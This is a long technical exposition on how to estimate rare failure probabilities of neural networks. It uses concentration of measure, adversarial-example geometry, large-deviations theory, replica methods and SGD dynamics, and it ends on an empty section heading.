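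The usual way to control the worst case is the union bound, which adds up the probabilities of failure over all prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), there are about 10^94 prompts that are 20 tokens long, so the probability of failure on each one has to be below 10^−94 for the bound to be useful. If a harm score between 0 and 1 has Gaussian tails, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across training runs, the bound guarantees only that every score is within about 21 standard deviations of its mean. That margin is more than 1, so it doesn't rule out any score. The union bound is pessimistic because it ignores the fact that similar prompts get similar scores. A proof that used this fact could give a tighter bound, but it would have to establish how similar the scores are, which can't be determined from the average score.

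### How concentration can put failures close by

High-dimensional geometry can even make rare failures easier to reach. Let each input be a list of n independent standard normal numbers, and let E be any set of inputs with total probability μ. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal number is below t. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is then

P(x lies within distance r of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r).

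If a model fails on one in a million of these inputs, μ is 10⁻⁶ and Φ⁻¹(μ) is −4.75. The right-hand side is then Φ(0), or one half, at r = 4.75 and reaches 99% at about r = 7.1. So at least half of all inputs lie within 4.75 of a failure, and at least 99% lie within about 7.1. With n = 3,000, a typical input has length 55, so a change of 4.75 is less than 9% of its length.

The extreme case is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For example, the model might fail whenever the first number on the list exceeds 4.75. That number is usually near zero, so a typical input is about 4.75 away from failure. For any other failure set with the same probability, an input is at least as likely to lie within a given distance of the set. The change can also be spread across all 3,000 numbers. If the model fails when their sum is extremely high, raising each number by 0.087 moves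 a typical input into the failure region.

Random changes of the same size almost never reach a failure. A random step of length 4.75 in 3,000 dimensions moves an input only about 0.09 along the direction that leads to failure, because nearly all of the step goes in other directions. A model can therefore pass millions of random tests even though a directed search finds a failure close to almost every input. Making failures rarer moves them away only slowly. If the failure rate falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the distance within which half of all inputs have a failure increases only from 4.75 to 7.03.

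Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a task to observe this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The inputs were random points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network had to decide which sphere each point was on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more. It made no errors on the test points, so by the 3/n rule its error rate is below about 0.15 in a million.

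They then started from random points and moved along the sphere in whatever direction increased the loss. This search did find errors, and on the inner sphere they were on average 0.18 from the starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved an isoperimetric bound for the sphere that holds for every model. In 500 dimensions, if a model has an error rate of one in a million, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error can be no more than about 0.21. They trained 60 networks of three very different designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the errors were about as far away as the bound allows. On this task, the error rate alone therefore explains how close the errors were, without any weakness peculiar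 to the networks.

One of the designs was simple enough for them to calculate exactly when it was perfect. Each of its 500 coefficients had to lie within a certain range. After training on a million examples, more than half of the coefficients were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was far below one in a billion because the coefficients' errors cancelled out on typical inputs. In another run, they started from a network with no errors and trained it further. Its average loss fell while its worst-case loss rose sharply, and within 1,000 training steps the search could find errors again. But this design reached a perfect solution when they gave it fresh examples throughout training.

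Adversarial examples may arise even without training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that they exist in various image-processing networks with random weights.

### How far do real data fit this picture?

Photographs and sentences are not Gaussian, and the strength of the geometric argument depends on how much that matters. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended it to images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, provided that the probability density of each class of image never exceeds some number U. Take a class that the model assigns to no more than half of all possible images. Then a random image from this class is either misclassified already or within distance r of a misclassified one, with probability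 at least

1 − U exp(−2πr²)/(2πr).

If every possible image is equally likely, U is 1 and the guarantee is very strong. At r = 1 it covers 99.97% of images, even though the space of images with 3,072 pixel values measures 55 from corner to corner. But real images occupy a tiny part of that space, which makes U enormous. Suppose the only restriction on a class is that every pixel value falls in the lower half of its range. U is then 2^3072, and the formula guarantees nothing until r reaches about 18.4. A change of that size isn't small, since two random images from this class are typically only 11.3 apart.

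Shafahi and colleagues therefore blame the distribution of the data more than the number of dimensions. Replacing each pixel of an image with a block of identical pixels multiplies the number of dimensions. They proved that enlarging the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in this way leaves the fundamental limit on robustness unchanged once the size of the attack is scaled to match. They also compared enlarged digits with the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which have almost the same number of dimensions. Classifiers of the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without training against attacks.

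Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tried to measure the effect in the data themselves. For a given error rate, they searched for a set containing about that share of the images, with as few other images near it as possible. Geometry alone couldn't force a model with that error rate to be more vulnerable than that set. On CIFAR-10, they allowed an attacker to change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The set they found contained 14% of the images, and its neighbourhood contained 29%. A leading attack-resistant classifier of the time had a similar error rate, 12.7%, but attacks succeeded on 53% of images. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 8.3% for the set's neighbourhood and 10.7% for attacks on the classifier, so the gap that geometry couldn't explain was much smaller.

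In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) repeated the search with half-spaces and found sets with still smaller neighbourhoods. For the same attack on CIFAR-10, they raised the estimate of the robustness that geometry permits from about 82% to above 93%. They concluded that concentration isn't the main cause of adversarial examples in these image collections. But neither paper exhibits a classifier whose errors fall in a set with such a small neighbourhood, and possibly no practical training method can find one.

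Both measurements concern errors on at least 1% of images. The same method wouldn't work for failures at one in a million, because CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images and a set that rare would probably contain none of them. The published results therefore weaken the geometric explanation of ordinary adversarial examples, but they don't show how close the much rarer failures are.

The Gaussian assumption holds by construction in one realistic case, an image with random Gaussian noise added to it. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) considers noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value, which moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 5.5. If a model with a flat decision boundary gets 1% of these noisy images wrong, its nearest error is only 0.23 from the original image. Cutting the error rate to one in a million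 would roughly double that distance, to 0.48. Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues searched for errors near test images, they mostly found them at about the distances a flat boundary would give. The isoperimetric inequality applies to the noisy images whatever the shape of the boundary, and all five models they examined came close to its limit.

Text needs a different measure of distance, such as the number of words changed. A version of the argument in Shafahi and colleagues covers this case if we assume that the words are independent. For prompts of 1,000 words and a failure rate of one in a million, at least half of all prompts would be within 121 word changes of a failure. Words in real prompts are nowhere near independent, and most of the altered prompts would be gibberish, so this is an illustration, not an estimate for any deployed model. Even for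 images, much of the research concerns untargeted attacks, which aim to cause any mistake rather than a particular one. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) notes that this is true of most work on adversarial examples. People who worry about a particular dangerous behaviour need to know about the inputs that produce it, which may be far rarer than inputs that cause mistakes in general.

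Some failures may never show up in random testing, however many inputs are tried. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) explains adversarial examples by the fact that real data often lie near a low-dimensional surface in a much larger space. A model can classify points on the surface well and still misclassify points just off it, and there are many directions off the surface. If all the test inputs lie exactly on the surface, the rate of these off-surface failures in testing is zero, but an attacker who can move inputs off the surface may find one next to almost every input.

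## What does large-deviations theory say about events far from the typical?

Concentration bounds give an upper limit on the probability of a rare event, but the true probability may be far lower. Large-deviations theory estimates the probability itself, or at least how fast it falls as a system grows. We already used it when we counted binary students and found that the chance that a student picked at random from the 2^N has overlap R with the teacher is about exp(−N[log 2 − s(R)]). Touchette (2008), in *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics*, argues that the mathematics of statistical mechanics as a whole is the theory of large deviations.

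### Three scales of fluctuation

Suppose a model fails on each request with probability 1%, independently of the other requests, and a tester checks n requests. By the law of large numbers, the fraction of failures approaches its typical value of 1% as n grows. The central limit theorem describes the ordinary scatter of this fraction around 1%, which is roughly normal and shrinks as 1/√n. In 1,000 requests the tester expects 10 failures with a standard deviation of 3.1, so about 19 in 20 batches of this size contain between 4 and 16 failures.

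A large deviation, such as a batch in which 5% of the requests fail, stays the same size as n grows. That failure rate is 12.7 standard deviations above the mean when n is 1,000 and 127 when n is 100,000, and its probability falls exponentially as n grows.

Let S be the fraction of failures in n requests. S satisfies a large-deviation principle with rate function I if, for large n,

P(S is close to s) ≈ exp(−n I(s)).

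Here ≈ means that −(1/n) log P tends to I(s) as n grows. The rate function I is never negative and is zero at the typical value. For a range of outcomes, such as "at least 5%", only the smallest value of I in the range matters, because the other outcomes are exponentially less likely. The exponent doesn't have to grow in proportion to n. *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics* (Burenev, Cloete and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a random symmetric matrix with N rows, where the probability of an unusual share of large eigenvalues falls as exp(−N² I).

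For independent trials with failure rate p, the rate function is

I(s) = s log(s/p) + (1−s) log((1−s)/(1−p)).

With p = 1% and s = 5%, this is 0.0413 per trial. Over 1,000 trials it adds up to 41.3, and exp(−41.3) is about 10^−18.

Extending the bell curve of the central limit theorem to this event replaces I(s) with the parabola (s−p)²/(2p(1−p)), which gives 0.0808 per trial and a probability of about 10^−35. This differs from the estimate using I(s) by 17 orders of magnitude. The table compares both estimates with the exact chance of at least a given number of failures in 1,000 trials.

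| Failures | Exact chance | From the rate function | From the bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0033 | 0.020 | 0.0064 |
| 30 | 2 × 10^−7 | 2 × 10^−6 | 2 × 10^−9 |
| 50 | 8 × 10^−20 | 1 × 10^−18 | 8 × 10^−36 |

Both estimates leave out any factor multiplying the exponential. At 20 failures, that missing factor matters more than the choice of exponent, and the bell curve happens to be closer to the true value. By 50 failures, the bell curve is too inaccurate to be useful.

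The parabola matches the rate function only near its lowest point. Touchette considers the match reliable for deviations of order 1/√n, or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 trials, but that range is already too wide for this lopsided example. The bell curve can also overestimate the probability of a rare event. The chance of no failures in 1,000 trials is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000. The rate function gives this exactly, while the bell curve gives a probability about 150 times too high.

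### Where the rate function comes from

Harald Cramér, a Swedish mathematician who worked on insurance, needed to know how likely many claims were to add up to a very large total. *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938, translated in 2018) explained why the central limit theorem was inadequate for this. The known error bound, of order (log n)/√n for a sum of n terms, limited only the difference between the true probability and the normal approximation. When both are tiny, their difference is tiny too, even if one is a billion times the other.

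The modern proof of his result has two halves. The upper half starts from Markov's inequality: if a quantity can't be negative and has mean m, it exceeds a with probability at most m/a. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the independent trials, with average S. For any positive number k, S is at least s exactly when exp(knS) is at least exp(kns), so

P(S ≥ s) ≤ E[exp(knS)] / exp(kns).

Because the trials are independent, the expectation on the right is a product of n equal factors. If we write λ(k) for log E[exp(kX)], where X is a single trial, the bound becomes exp(−n[ks − λ(k)]). It holds for every positive k, so we may pick the k that makes it smallest. For s above the mean this gives

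I(s) = max over k of [ks − λ(k)],

which mathematicians call the Legendre transform of λ. In the example, λ(k) is log(0.99 + 0.01e^k), the best k is 1.65, and the maximum is 0.0413. This half is true at every n, so the chance of 50 or more failures is certainly no more than 1.2 × 10^−18.

The other half has to show that the bound isn't far too generous. The trick is to change the distribution so that the rare event becomes typical. Exponential tilting multiplies the probability of each outcome x by exp(kx) and rescales so that the total is 1:

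p_k(x) = exp(kx) p(x) / E[exp(kX)].

Tilting with k = 1.65 multiplies the odds of failure by 5.2, which gives a failure rate of 5%. Under the tilted distribution, the most likely count in 1,000 trials is exactly 50 failures, with a probability of 5.8%. Every sequence with 50 failures has an original probability equal to its tilted probability times exp(−41.3), or about 1.2 × 10^−18. The original probability of exactly 50 failures is therefore 5.8% of 1.2 × 10^−18, or about 7 × 10^−20. Adding the probabilities of more than 50 failures gives the 8 × 10^−20 in the table.

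The 5.8% shrinks only as 1/√n when n grows, so it doesn't affect the exponent, and the upper bound gives the right rate. This result is Cramér's theorem, which applies to averages of independent, identically distributed quantities for which E[exp(kX)] is finite when k is near zero.

Burenev and colleagues describe a second use of the tilted distribution. Suppose we generate a great many batches from the original distribution and keep only those whose average happens to be s. As n gets larger, the trials in these selected batches look more and more like independent draws from the tilted distribution. In the example, the few batches with 50 failures look like ordinary batches from a model that fails 5% of the time. (Tilting also serves as a model of reward training, and as a way to sample a language model's rare completions, as in Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), *Rare Event Analysis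 of Large Language Models*.)

### Sanov's theorem and KL divergence

Cramér's theorem concerns a single number, the average. Sanov's theorem covers the whole histogram of outcomes. Suppose each trial has several possible outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and let l₁, l₂ and so on be the fractions that actually turn up in n trials. The probability of seeing a particular set of fractions is about exp(−n D(l‖p)), where

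D(l‖p) = Σ lᵢ log(lᵢ/pᵢ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of l from p, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the fractions equal the probabilities and positive otherwise. With only two outcomes, it reduces to the rate function for failures, so the 0.0413 above is the KL divergence of a 5% failure rate from a 1% one. Burenev and colleagues note that Boltzmann did the same calculation for the particles of a gas 80 years before Sanov.

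KL divergence depends on direction, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has a probability of around 10^−18 of showing a 5% rate in 1,000 trials. If the true rate is 5% and the observed rate is 1%, the divergence is smaller, at 0.0247 nats per trial, and the probability is around 10^−11. Both probabilities are negligible, but the second is about ten million times the first. At least with these two rates, a bad model is more likely to be mistaken for a good one than the reverse.

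### Rare events happen in the least unlikely way

Most rare events can happen in more than one way, and each way has its own exponent. Because the probabilities are exponentially small, the way with the smallest exponent accounts for nearly all of the total. The general rule, called the contraction principle, is that the rate function for a given value of a summary is the smallest value of the rate function among all the detailed outcomes that produce it. A large-deviation calculation therefore shows what a failure will probably look like and estimates how often it will happen.

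Suppose a model makes a minor mistake, with a loss of 1, on 1% of requests and a major mistake, with a loss of 10, on 0.1%. In 1,000 requests we expect ten minor mistakes and one major one, for a total loss of 20. How might the total for such a batch reach 100?

Suppose a batch usually has 10 minor mistakes, which cost 1 each, and one major mistake, which costs 10. The batch would cost 100 if the minor mistakes rose to 90 and the major ones stayed at one, but by Sanov's theorem the probability of that is around 10^−53. Tilting finds the most likely way to reach 100. It multiplies the weight of a minor mistake by 1.24 and that of a major one by 1.24^10, or about 8.9, so a typical batch that costs 100 has about 12 minor mistakes and 9 major ones. The probability of such a batch is around one in 100,000. Someone who wanted to prevent these batches should therefore work on the major mistakes,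 even though minor ones are usually ten times as common.

The most likely way for a rare event to happen depends on what we measure. Burenev and colleagues consider a particle that random noise pushes about while a spring pulls it back towards zero. If we look only at the rare histories in which its average position over a long time is 4, the particle moves as though the spring pulled it towards 4 instead, with the same stiffness. If we select histories in which the average of its *squared* position is 4, compared with a typical value of one half, the particle still hovers around zero, but as though the spring were eight times weaker. In both cases the deviation is spread over the whole history rather than concentrated in one large excursion.

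### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

An exponent gives only part of a probability. In the main example, exp(−nI) is 14 times the exact chance, but this factor doesn't affect the exponent because log 14 divided by n approaches zero as n grows. The missing factor, or prefactor, needs a separate calculation, which we could do here because the trials were so simple. For more complicated systems, Wang and Rhee (2023), in *Large Deviations and Metastability Analysis for Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems*, explain that the classical theory typically gives the time until a rare transition only up to its exponential rate, and that finding the prefactor takes different methods. A factor of 14 is small beside 17 orders of magnitude, but it is the difference between a failure every day and one every two weeks.

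A more serious difficulty is that the calculation assumes we know the distribution the trials come from. The effect of small errors in that distribution also grows exponentially with the number of trials. If the true failure rate is 1.1% instead of 1%, the chance of 5% failures in 1,000 trials is about 45 times larger. If it is 2%, the chance rises from 10^−18 to about 10^−7. A tester who measured the rate on 1,000 requests would have a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so the measurement could easily be off by the 0.1 points that produce the 45-fold error.

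If failures come in clusters, the failure rate alone isn't enough to calculate the chance of an unusually large number of them. Large-deviations theory can handle dependent trials, but the dependence has to be specified. Burenev and colleagues treat a sequence of 0s and 1s in which each entry repeats the previous one with a fixed probability. The long-run share of 1s is one half whatever that probability is. We can use their formula to calculate the chance that 1s make up 70% of 1,000 entries. It is about 10^−36 if the entries are independent, but about 10^−4 if each entry repeats the last one 90% of the time. We couldn't distinguish these sequences by measuring only the average. Requests to a language model often arrive in related groups, such as the successive turns of one conversation, so it is a strong assumption to treat them as independent.

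Large-deviations theory also requires a large parameter. In these examples it is the number of trials, and in a noisy physical system it may be the number of particles or the inverse of the noise strength. A single answer to a single prompt has no obvious large parameter. We can always write its failure probability as exp(−nI) for some n and I, but this only changes the notation unless we have a theory of how the probability changes with n.

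### One big jump

Cramér's theorem requires E[exp(kX)] to be finite for some range of k around zero. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if this expectation is infinite for every positive k. For such distributions, the upper bound in the proof is infinite and therefore uninformative, and there is no tilted distribution to draw from. The rare event also happens in a different way than it does when Cramér's theorem applies.

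Suppose the loss from each of 1,000 incidents exceeds x with probability x^(−3), for every x above 1. The mean loss is 1.5 and the variance is 0.75, so the central limit theorem applies. For the average loss to exceed 2.5, the total must exceed its usual value of 1,500 by more than 1,000. The most likely way for this to happen is for one incident to cause a loss of about 1,000 while the others stay ordinary. Each of the 1,000 incidents has a 10^−9 probability of causing a loss that large, so the chance is about one in a million, whereas the bell curve would give about 10^−290.

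With 10,000 incidents, the single loss has to be ten times larger, and the chance falls to about 10^−8, so ten times as many incidents make the event only 100 times rarer. Because the probability falls as a power of n, −(1/n) log P tends to zero and the rate function is zero at every value above the mean. Touchette gives a two-sided version of this example in which the central limit theorem holds but the rate function is zero everywhere, so the large-deviation principle provides no useful information.

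When losses are heavy-tailed, an extreme total usually comes from one very large loss. Probability theorists call this the principle of a single big jump. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) states that, far enough into the tail, the sum of the losses has the same distribution as the largest loss. Wang and Rhee contrast a "conspiracy principle" for light tails, under which every part of the system behaves slightly oddly, with a "catastrophe principle" for heavy tails, under which a few parts fail spectacularly and the rest look normal. Someone monitoring the running average may get some warning of a failure caused by many small changes, but no warning of a failure caused by a single big jump.

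One large term can also produce the deviation when the tail is lighter than a power law. For example, if a loss X exceeds x with probability exp(−√x), all its moments are finite, but E[exp(kX)] is infinite for every positive k. *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables* (2026) deals with quantities of this kind. In this example, the probability of the deviation falls roughly as exp(−c√n) for some constant c, faster than any power of n but slower than an exponential.

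If a contract limits each loss in the power-law example to 600, adding 1,000 to the total takes at least two incidents, and the chance of that happening drops from one in a million to roughly one in ten billion. *The fewest-big-jumps principle and an application to random graphs* (2022) proves a general result for caps like this: the sum becomes large through the smallest sufficient number of big terms. Wang and Rhee extend the idea to systems that change over time. Their main example is training neural networks with gradient clipping, which shortens any step longer than a set length. When the steps are heavy-tailed, clipping can raise the number of jumps needed to leave a region of weights from one to several, and the time needed to leave changes abruptly with the clipping length.

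A count of failures, like an error rate, can't be heavy-tailed, but the damage that failures do can be. Cramér's theorem may therefore apply to the number of failures but not to the total harm they cause.

### A single trigger

Even a count of failures does not follow the exponential law if one event decides many trials at once. The coding assistant deletes a user's files once in a million requests, on average over training runs. If each request independently has a one-in-a-million risk, the chance that 5% or more of 1,000 requests end in deletions is about 10^−214. If instead one training run in a million produces a model that deletes files every time, that chance is one in a million, however many requests there are.

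Burenev and colleagues give an example with the same structure. They take the average of n independent standard normal numbers and add a coin toss worth +1 or −1. The result concentrates near +1 or −1, and its rate function is zero at both. The result is 0 only if the average cancels the coin toss. The rate there is one half, so with n = 100 the probability is around exp(−50), or 2 × 10^−22. The Legendre transform can't produce this rate function, because it only produces functions without a hump in the middle. It gives a rate of zero for every value between −1 and +1, which wrongly implies that none of them is exponentially rare.

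The example is more worrying if the coin lands on +1 only once in a million tosses. As n grows, −(1/n) log(10^−6) still tends to zero, so the rate function still has a zero at +1. A zero normally marks a typical value, but here it marks an event that almost nobody will see. On the exponential scale, a fixed chance of one in a million is indistinguishable from certainty. To estimate how often such a trigger occurs, we need information about the trigger itself, which more trials with the coin already on −1 won't supply.

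## How far has large-deviations theory been carried into neural networks?

The replica trick removes the influence of rare training sets by letting the number of replicas, n, go to zero. If we keep n nonzero, the same calculation gives the probability of those training sets. Physicists worked this out for disordered magnets years before mathematicians proved large-deviation principles for neural networks.

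### Keeping the number of replicas finite

Let x = (1/N) log Z for one training set, where N is the size of the system. Then Z^n = exp(nNx), so the replica moment E[Z^n] is the same kind of exponential average that appears in the proof of Cramér's theorem, with n as the tilt. Define

ψ(n) = lim (1/N) log E[Z^n] as N goes to infinity.

If ψ is finite and differentiable, the Gärtner–Ellis theorem, which extends Cramér's theorem to dependent quantities, gives the rate function

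I(x) = max over n of [nx − ψ(n)].

*Large deviations of the free energy in the p-spin glass spherical model* (Pastore, Di Gioacchino and Rotondo, 2019) sets out this step and notes that most replica results concern only the limit n → 0. The slope of ψ at zero is the typical value of x. Positive n selects instances with unusually large Z, and negative n selects those with unusually small Z.

The earlier product of 100 factors, each equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.6, shows what each n selects.

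| n | Factors of 1.5 in the products that dominate E[Z^n] | Value of Z | Probability from the rate function |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 29 | 2 × 10^−11 | 8 × 10^−5 |
| 0 | 50 | 0.005 | 1 (typical) |
| 1 | 71 | 1.7 million | 8 × 10^−5 |
| 2 | 86 | 1.3 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^−13 |

At n = 1, multiplying the value by its probability gives 131, the annealed average.

Physicists usually quote the free energy, which is −log Z up to scale, so a large Z means a low free energy. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, every pair of N two-valued spins has a random coupling. Parisi and Rizzo (2007), in *Large Deviations in the Free-Energy of Mean-Field Spin-Glasses*, calculated how rarely a sample of this model has an unusually low free energy. They found that −(1/nN) log E[Z^n] moves away from its typical value in proportion to n^5, rather than in proportion to n as it would with bell-curve fluctuations. After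 the Legendre transform, the probability of a free energy Δ below the typical value falls as exp(−aNΔ^(6/5)) for small Δ, with an exponent of 6/5 instead of the bell curve's 2.

At zero temperature, a is about 1.62 and the typical energy per spin is −0.763. With 10,000 spins, the chance that the energy per spin is 0.01 lower than this is therefore around 10^−28. Their curve agreed well with existing simulations. A rival calculation had predicted that these probabilities fall faster than exponentially, but Parisi and Rizzo report in *Phase diagram and large deviations in the free-energy of mean-field spin-glasses* (2008) that the mathematician Michel Talagrand proved their approach correct for positive n.

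Unusually high free energies are far rarer than unusually low ones. Their probability falls as exp(−N²L), and *Universality and Deviations in Disordered Systems* (2009) finds that L grows as Δ^(12/5) for a free energy Δ above the typical value. In Pastore and colleagues' explanation, one exceptional part can lower the free energy, but all the parts have to change together to raise it. In the spherical model they studied, where the spins are continuous, even a weak magnetic field makes the probability of unusually high free energies fall only exponentially with N, as it does for unusually low ones.

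Rare instances can also differ from typical ones in kind. Parisi and Rizzo illustrate this with the random energy model, whose 2^N states have independent random energies. At high temperature, an enormous number of ordinary states determine the partition function Z. The probability that all their energies shift is of order exp(−2^N), whereas the probability that one state falls far below the rest is only exponentially small in N. That one state has no noticeable effect until its energy is low enough for it to outweigh all the others together, at which point it dominates Z. Free energies slightly below the typical value are therefore much rarer than free energies well below it. Someone who looked only at typical samples and small departures from them would miss these cases.

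A replica calculation that is right for typical samples may be wrong for rare ones. The simplest version assumes replica symmetry, which means that every pair of replicas has the same overlap. For one spherical model in a magnetic field, this assumption gives the correct typical energy, but a later proof confirmed the resulting rate function over only part of its range. Lacroix-A-Chez-Toine, Fyodorov and Le Doussal (2023), in *Replica-symmetry breaking transitions in the large deviations of the ground-state*, traced the disagreement between the calculation and the proof to the assumption. Past a certain energy, describing the rare samples requires a solution in which the overlaps differ, even though describing typical samples does not.

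Cui, Saglietti and Zdeborová (2019), in *Large Deviations for the Perceptron Model and Consequences for Active Learning*, applied large-deviations theory to the teacher–student perceptron. They asked how much a student could learn from different subsets of a given size, all drawn from a fixed pool of random inputs. They measured this by the volume of weights that fit the labels, which is smaller when the subset is more informative. The number of subsets that leave a given volume is exponential in N. They calculated the exponent by assuming replica symmetry, but did not prove the result.

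They compared the predictions with simulations of perceptrons with 2,000 weights and a pool of 6,000 inputs. There are about 10^1657 ways to choose 2,000 of these inputs for training. Random choices gave the typical volume the theory predicts. An algorithm that could see all the labels came near the smallest possible volume, and one that couldn't see them in advance roughly halved the volume with each example. Both reached training sets that random choice would essentially never produce. A large-deviation probability applies only to the stated way of drawing the training set, so it doesn't bound the risk when someone selects the set deliberately.

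### Networks with random weights

Most of the rigorous theorems about neural networks concern untrained networks. Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization*, consider a fully connected network whose weights are independent Gaussians with variance one over the width of the previous layer. The widths of the hidden layers grow at least in proportion to n (here a measure of width, not the number of replicas). They prove a large-deviation principle with speed n for the network's output divided by √n.

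A network with one hidden layer of n neurons shows where the rate function comes from. Suppose the input makes each neuron's signal a standard normal number g, and the neuron passes on g if it is positive and 0 otherwise. (This is the common ReLU activation.) The average squared activity v of the hidden layer is typically 0.5. Given v, the output is Gaussian with variance v, so the cost of reaching an output of z√n is z²/2v. The hidden layer may also have an unusual v, which has its own cost J(v). The rate function is the cheapest combination:

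I(z) = min over v of [z²/2v + J(v)].

For z = 0.5, the minimum is at v = 0.85, where the output weights contribute 0.147 to the exponent and the hidden layer contributes 0.035. The total is 0.182, compared with 0.25 if the hidden layer stays typical. With 100 neurons, z = 0.5 corresponds to an output of 5, and the two exponents give probabilities of about 10^−8 and 10^−11. The Gaussian limit of wide networks therefore underestimates the probability of this output by a factor of nearly a thousand. In a deeper network, each layer adds a term that depends on the activity of the layer before it.

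The earlier theorems were narrower, according to Macci and colleagues. Macci, Pacchiarotti and Torrisi treated bounded activations on a finite set of inputs, while Andreis, Bassetti and Hirsch treated the whole output function but excluded ReLU. Vogel (2024), in *Large Deviations of Gaussian Neural Networks with ReLU activation*, included ReLU for finitely many inputs, though Macci and colleagues found a gap in the proof and filled it. Their own theorem covers ReLU and the output function over a closed and bounded region of inputs. The largest output in the region depends continuously on the output function, so the theorem also applies to the worst input in the region, which is more than a theorem about any fixed list of prompts could provide.

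Dividing by √n limits how useful this is. An output of z√n becomes more extreme as the network widens, but a safety threshold usually stays fixed. In the one-layer example, the output has a standard deviation of about 0.71, and the probability that it exceeds 3.36 is about one in a million in any sufficiently wide network. This probability does not fall with width, so the large-deviation principle for the rescaled output does not determine it.

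Bassetti, De Palma and Ladelli (2026), in *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks*, prove similar results for convolutional networks, which apply the same local weights across an image. The results hold as the number of channels, the separate features computed at each position, goes to infinity. They cover the covariances of the signals, the rescaled output, and the distribution of networks after conditioning on a finite number of observations.

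Conditioning on observations is closer to training, but their number stays fixed as the network grows. Noisy observations change the relative probability of two given covariances by a factor that doesn't grow with the number of channels, so the probability of an unusual covariance should still fall exponentially at the same rate as channels are added. Training a language model is very different, because the amount of data grows with the model and the data change its internal features.

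### Random training data

For a fixed model, Cramér's theorem applies to the training data. The chance that the model's average loss on m independent examples falls below its expected loss by a or more is at most exp(−mI(a)), where I comes from the distribution of the loss on one example. *PAC-Chernoff Bounds* (Masegosa and Ortega, 2023) uses this to bound the gap between a model's training loss and its expected loss.

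Training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for every model that training could have chosen. If there are M of them, the union bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

I(gap) ≤ log(M/δ)/m

for all of them at once. The function I differs between models. A model whose loss varies little from example to example has a steeper I and therefore a smaller guaranteed gap. Masegosa and Ortega use this to explain why some networks that fit their training data perfectly generalise better than others, and argue that common methods such as regularisation and data augmentation favour models with small gaps.

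The bound is much weaker for rare failures. If a model fails with probability p, the probability of seeing no failures decays exponentially with the number of independent examples, at a rate of −log(1−p) per example, which is about p for small p. With a single model and δ = 5%, the bound becomes the earlier 3/n rule. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has a log M of about 1.1 × 10^10. Even if it made no errors on ten trillion independent training examples, the bound would guarantee only that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. Guaranteeing a rate below one in a million would take about 10^16 examples. A better rate function can't help much, because a rare failure barely changes the distribution of the loss.

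### Noise during training

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step, so the weights keep moving even near a minimum. The inverse of the step size η takes the place of system size. Consider one weight w with loss L(w) and gradient noise of variance s². For small η, its long-run probability density is proportional to about

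exp(−2L(w)/(ηs²)).

The speed is 1/η, where η is the step size, and the rate function is 2L/s², with the loss L measured from its lowest value. The weight takes around exp(2h/(ηs²)) steps to leave a valley by crossing a barrier of height h. With h = 0.1, s² = 1 and η = 0.01, that is about 500 million steps. Halving the step size raises it to about 2 × 10^17.

The noise usually varies across weight space, so SGD may not spend the most time in the lowest valley. Suppose a deep valley has a barrier of 0.1 and a noise variance of 1, and a shallower neighbouring valley has a barrier of 0.05 and a noise variance of 0.25. With η = 0.01, the exponents for leaving them are 20 and 40, so in the long run SGD spends about 500 million times as long in the shallower valley.

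Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues prove a general version for losses with many minima in *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024). SGD concentrates exponentially around the states of lowest "energy", which depends on both the loss and the noise, so these are not always the states of lowest loss. In *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* (2025), they show that the time to reach a global minimum depends exponentially on the hardest set of obstacles along the way.

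These results describe which weights SGD visits, and a rare failure may barely affect this. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a one-in-a-million failure adds at most 0.000001 to the average loss, so with η = 0.01 and s² = 1 the formula favours a model without the failure by a factor of at most 1.0002. Large-deviations theory can explain why SGD strongly favours one valley over another, but this preference may not help avoid the failure.

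Real training runs also end long before exponentially slow transitions could bring the weights to their long-run distribution. *Large deviations of one-hidden-layer neural networks* (Hirsch and Willhalm, 2024) instead follows the distribution of the weights during training, as the number of neurons and the number of steps grow together. Macci and colleagues describe large-deviation principles for training dynamics as a largely open problem and mention this work as an exception.

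### When the probability of a rare failure is predictable

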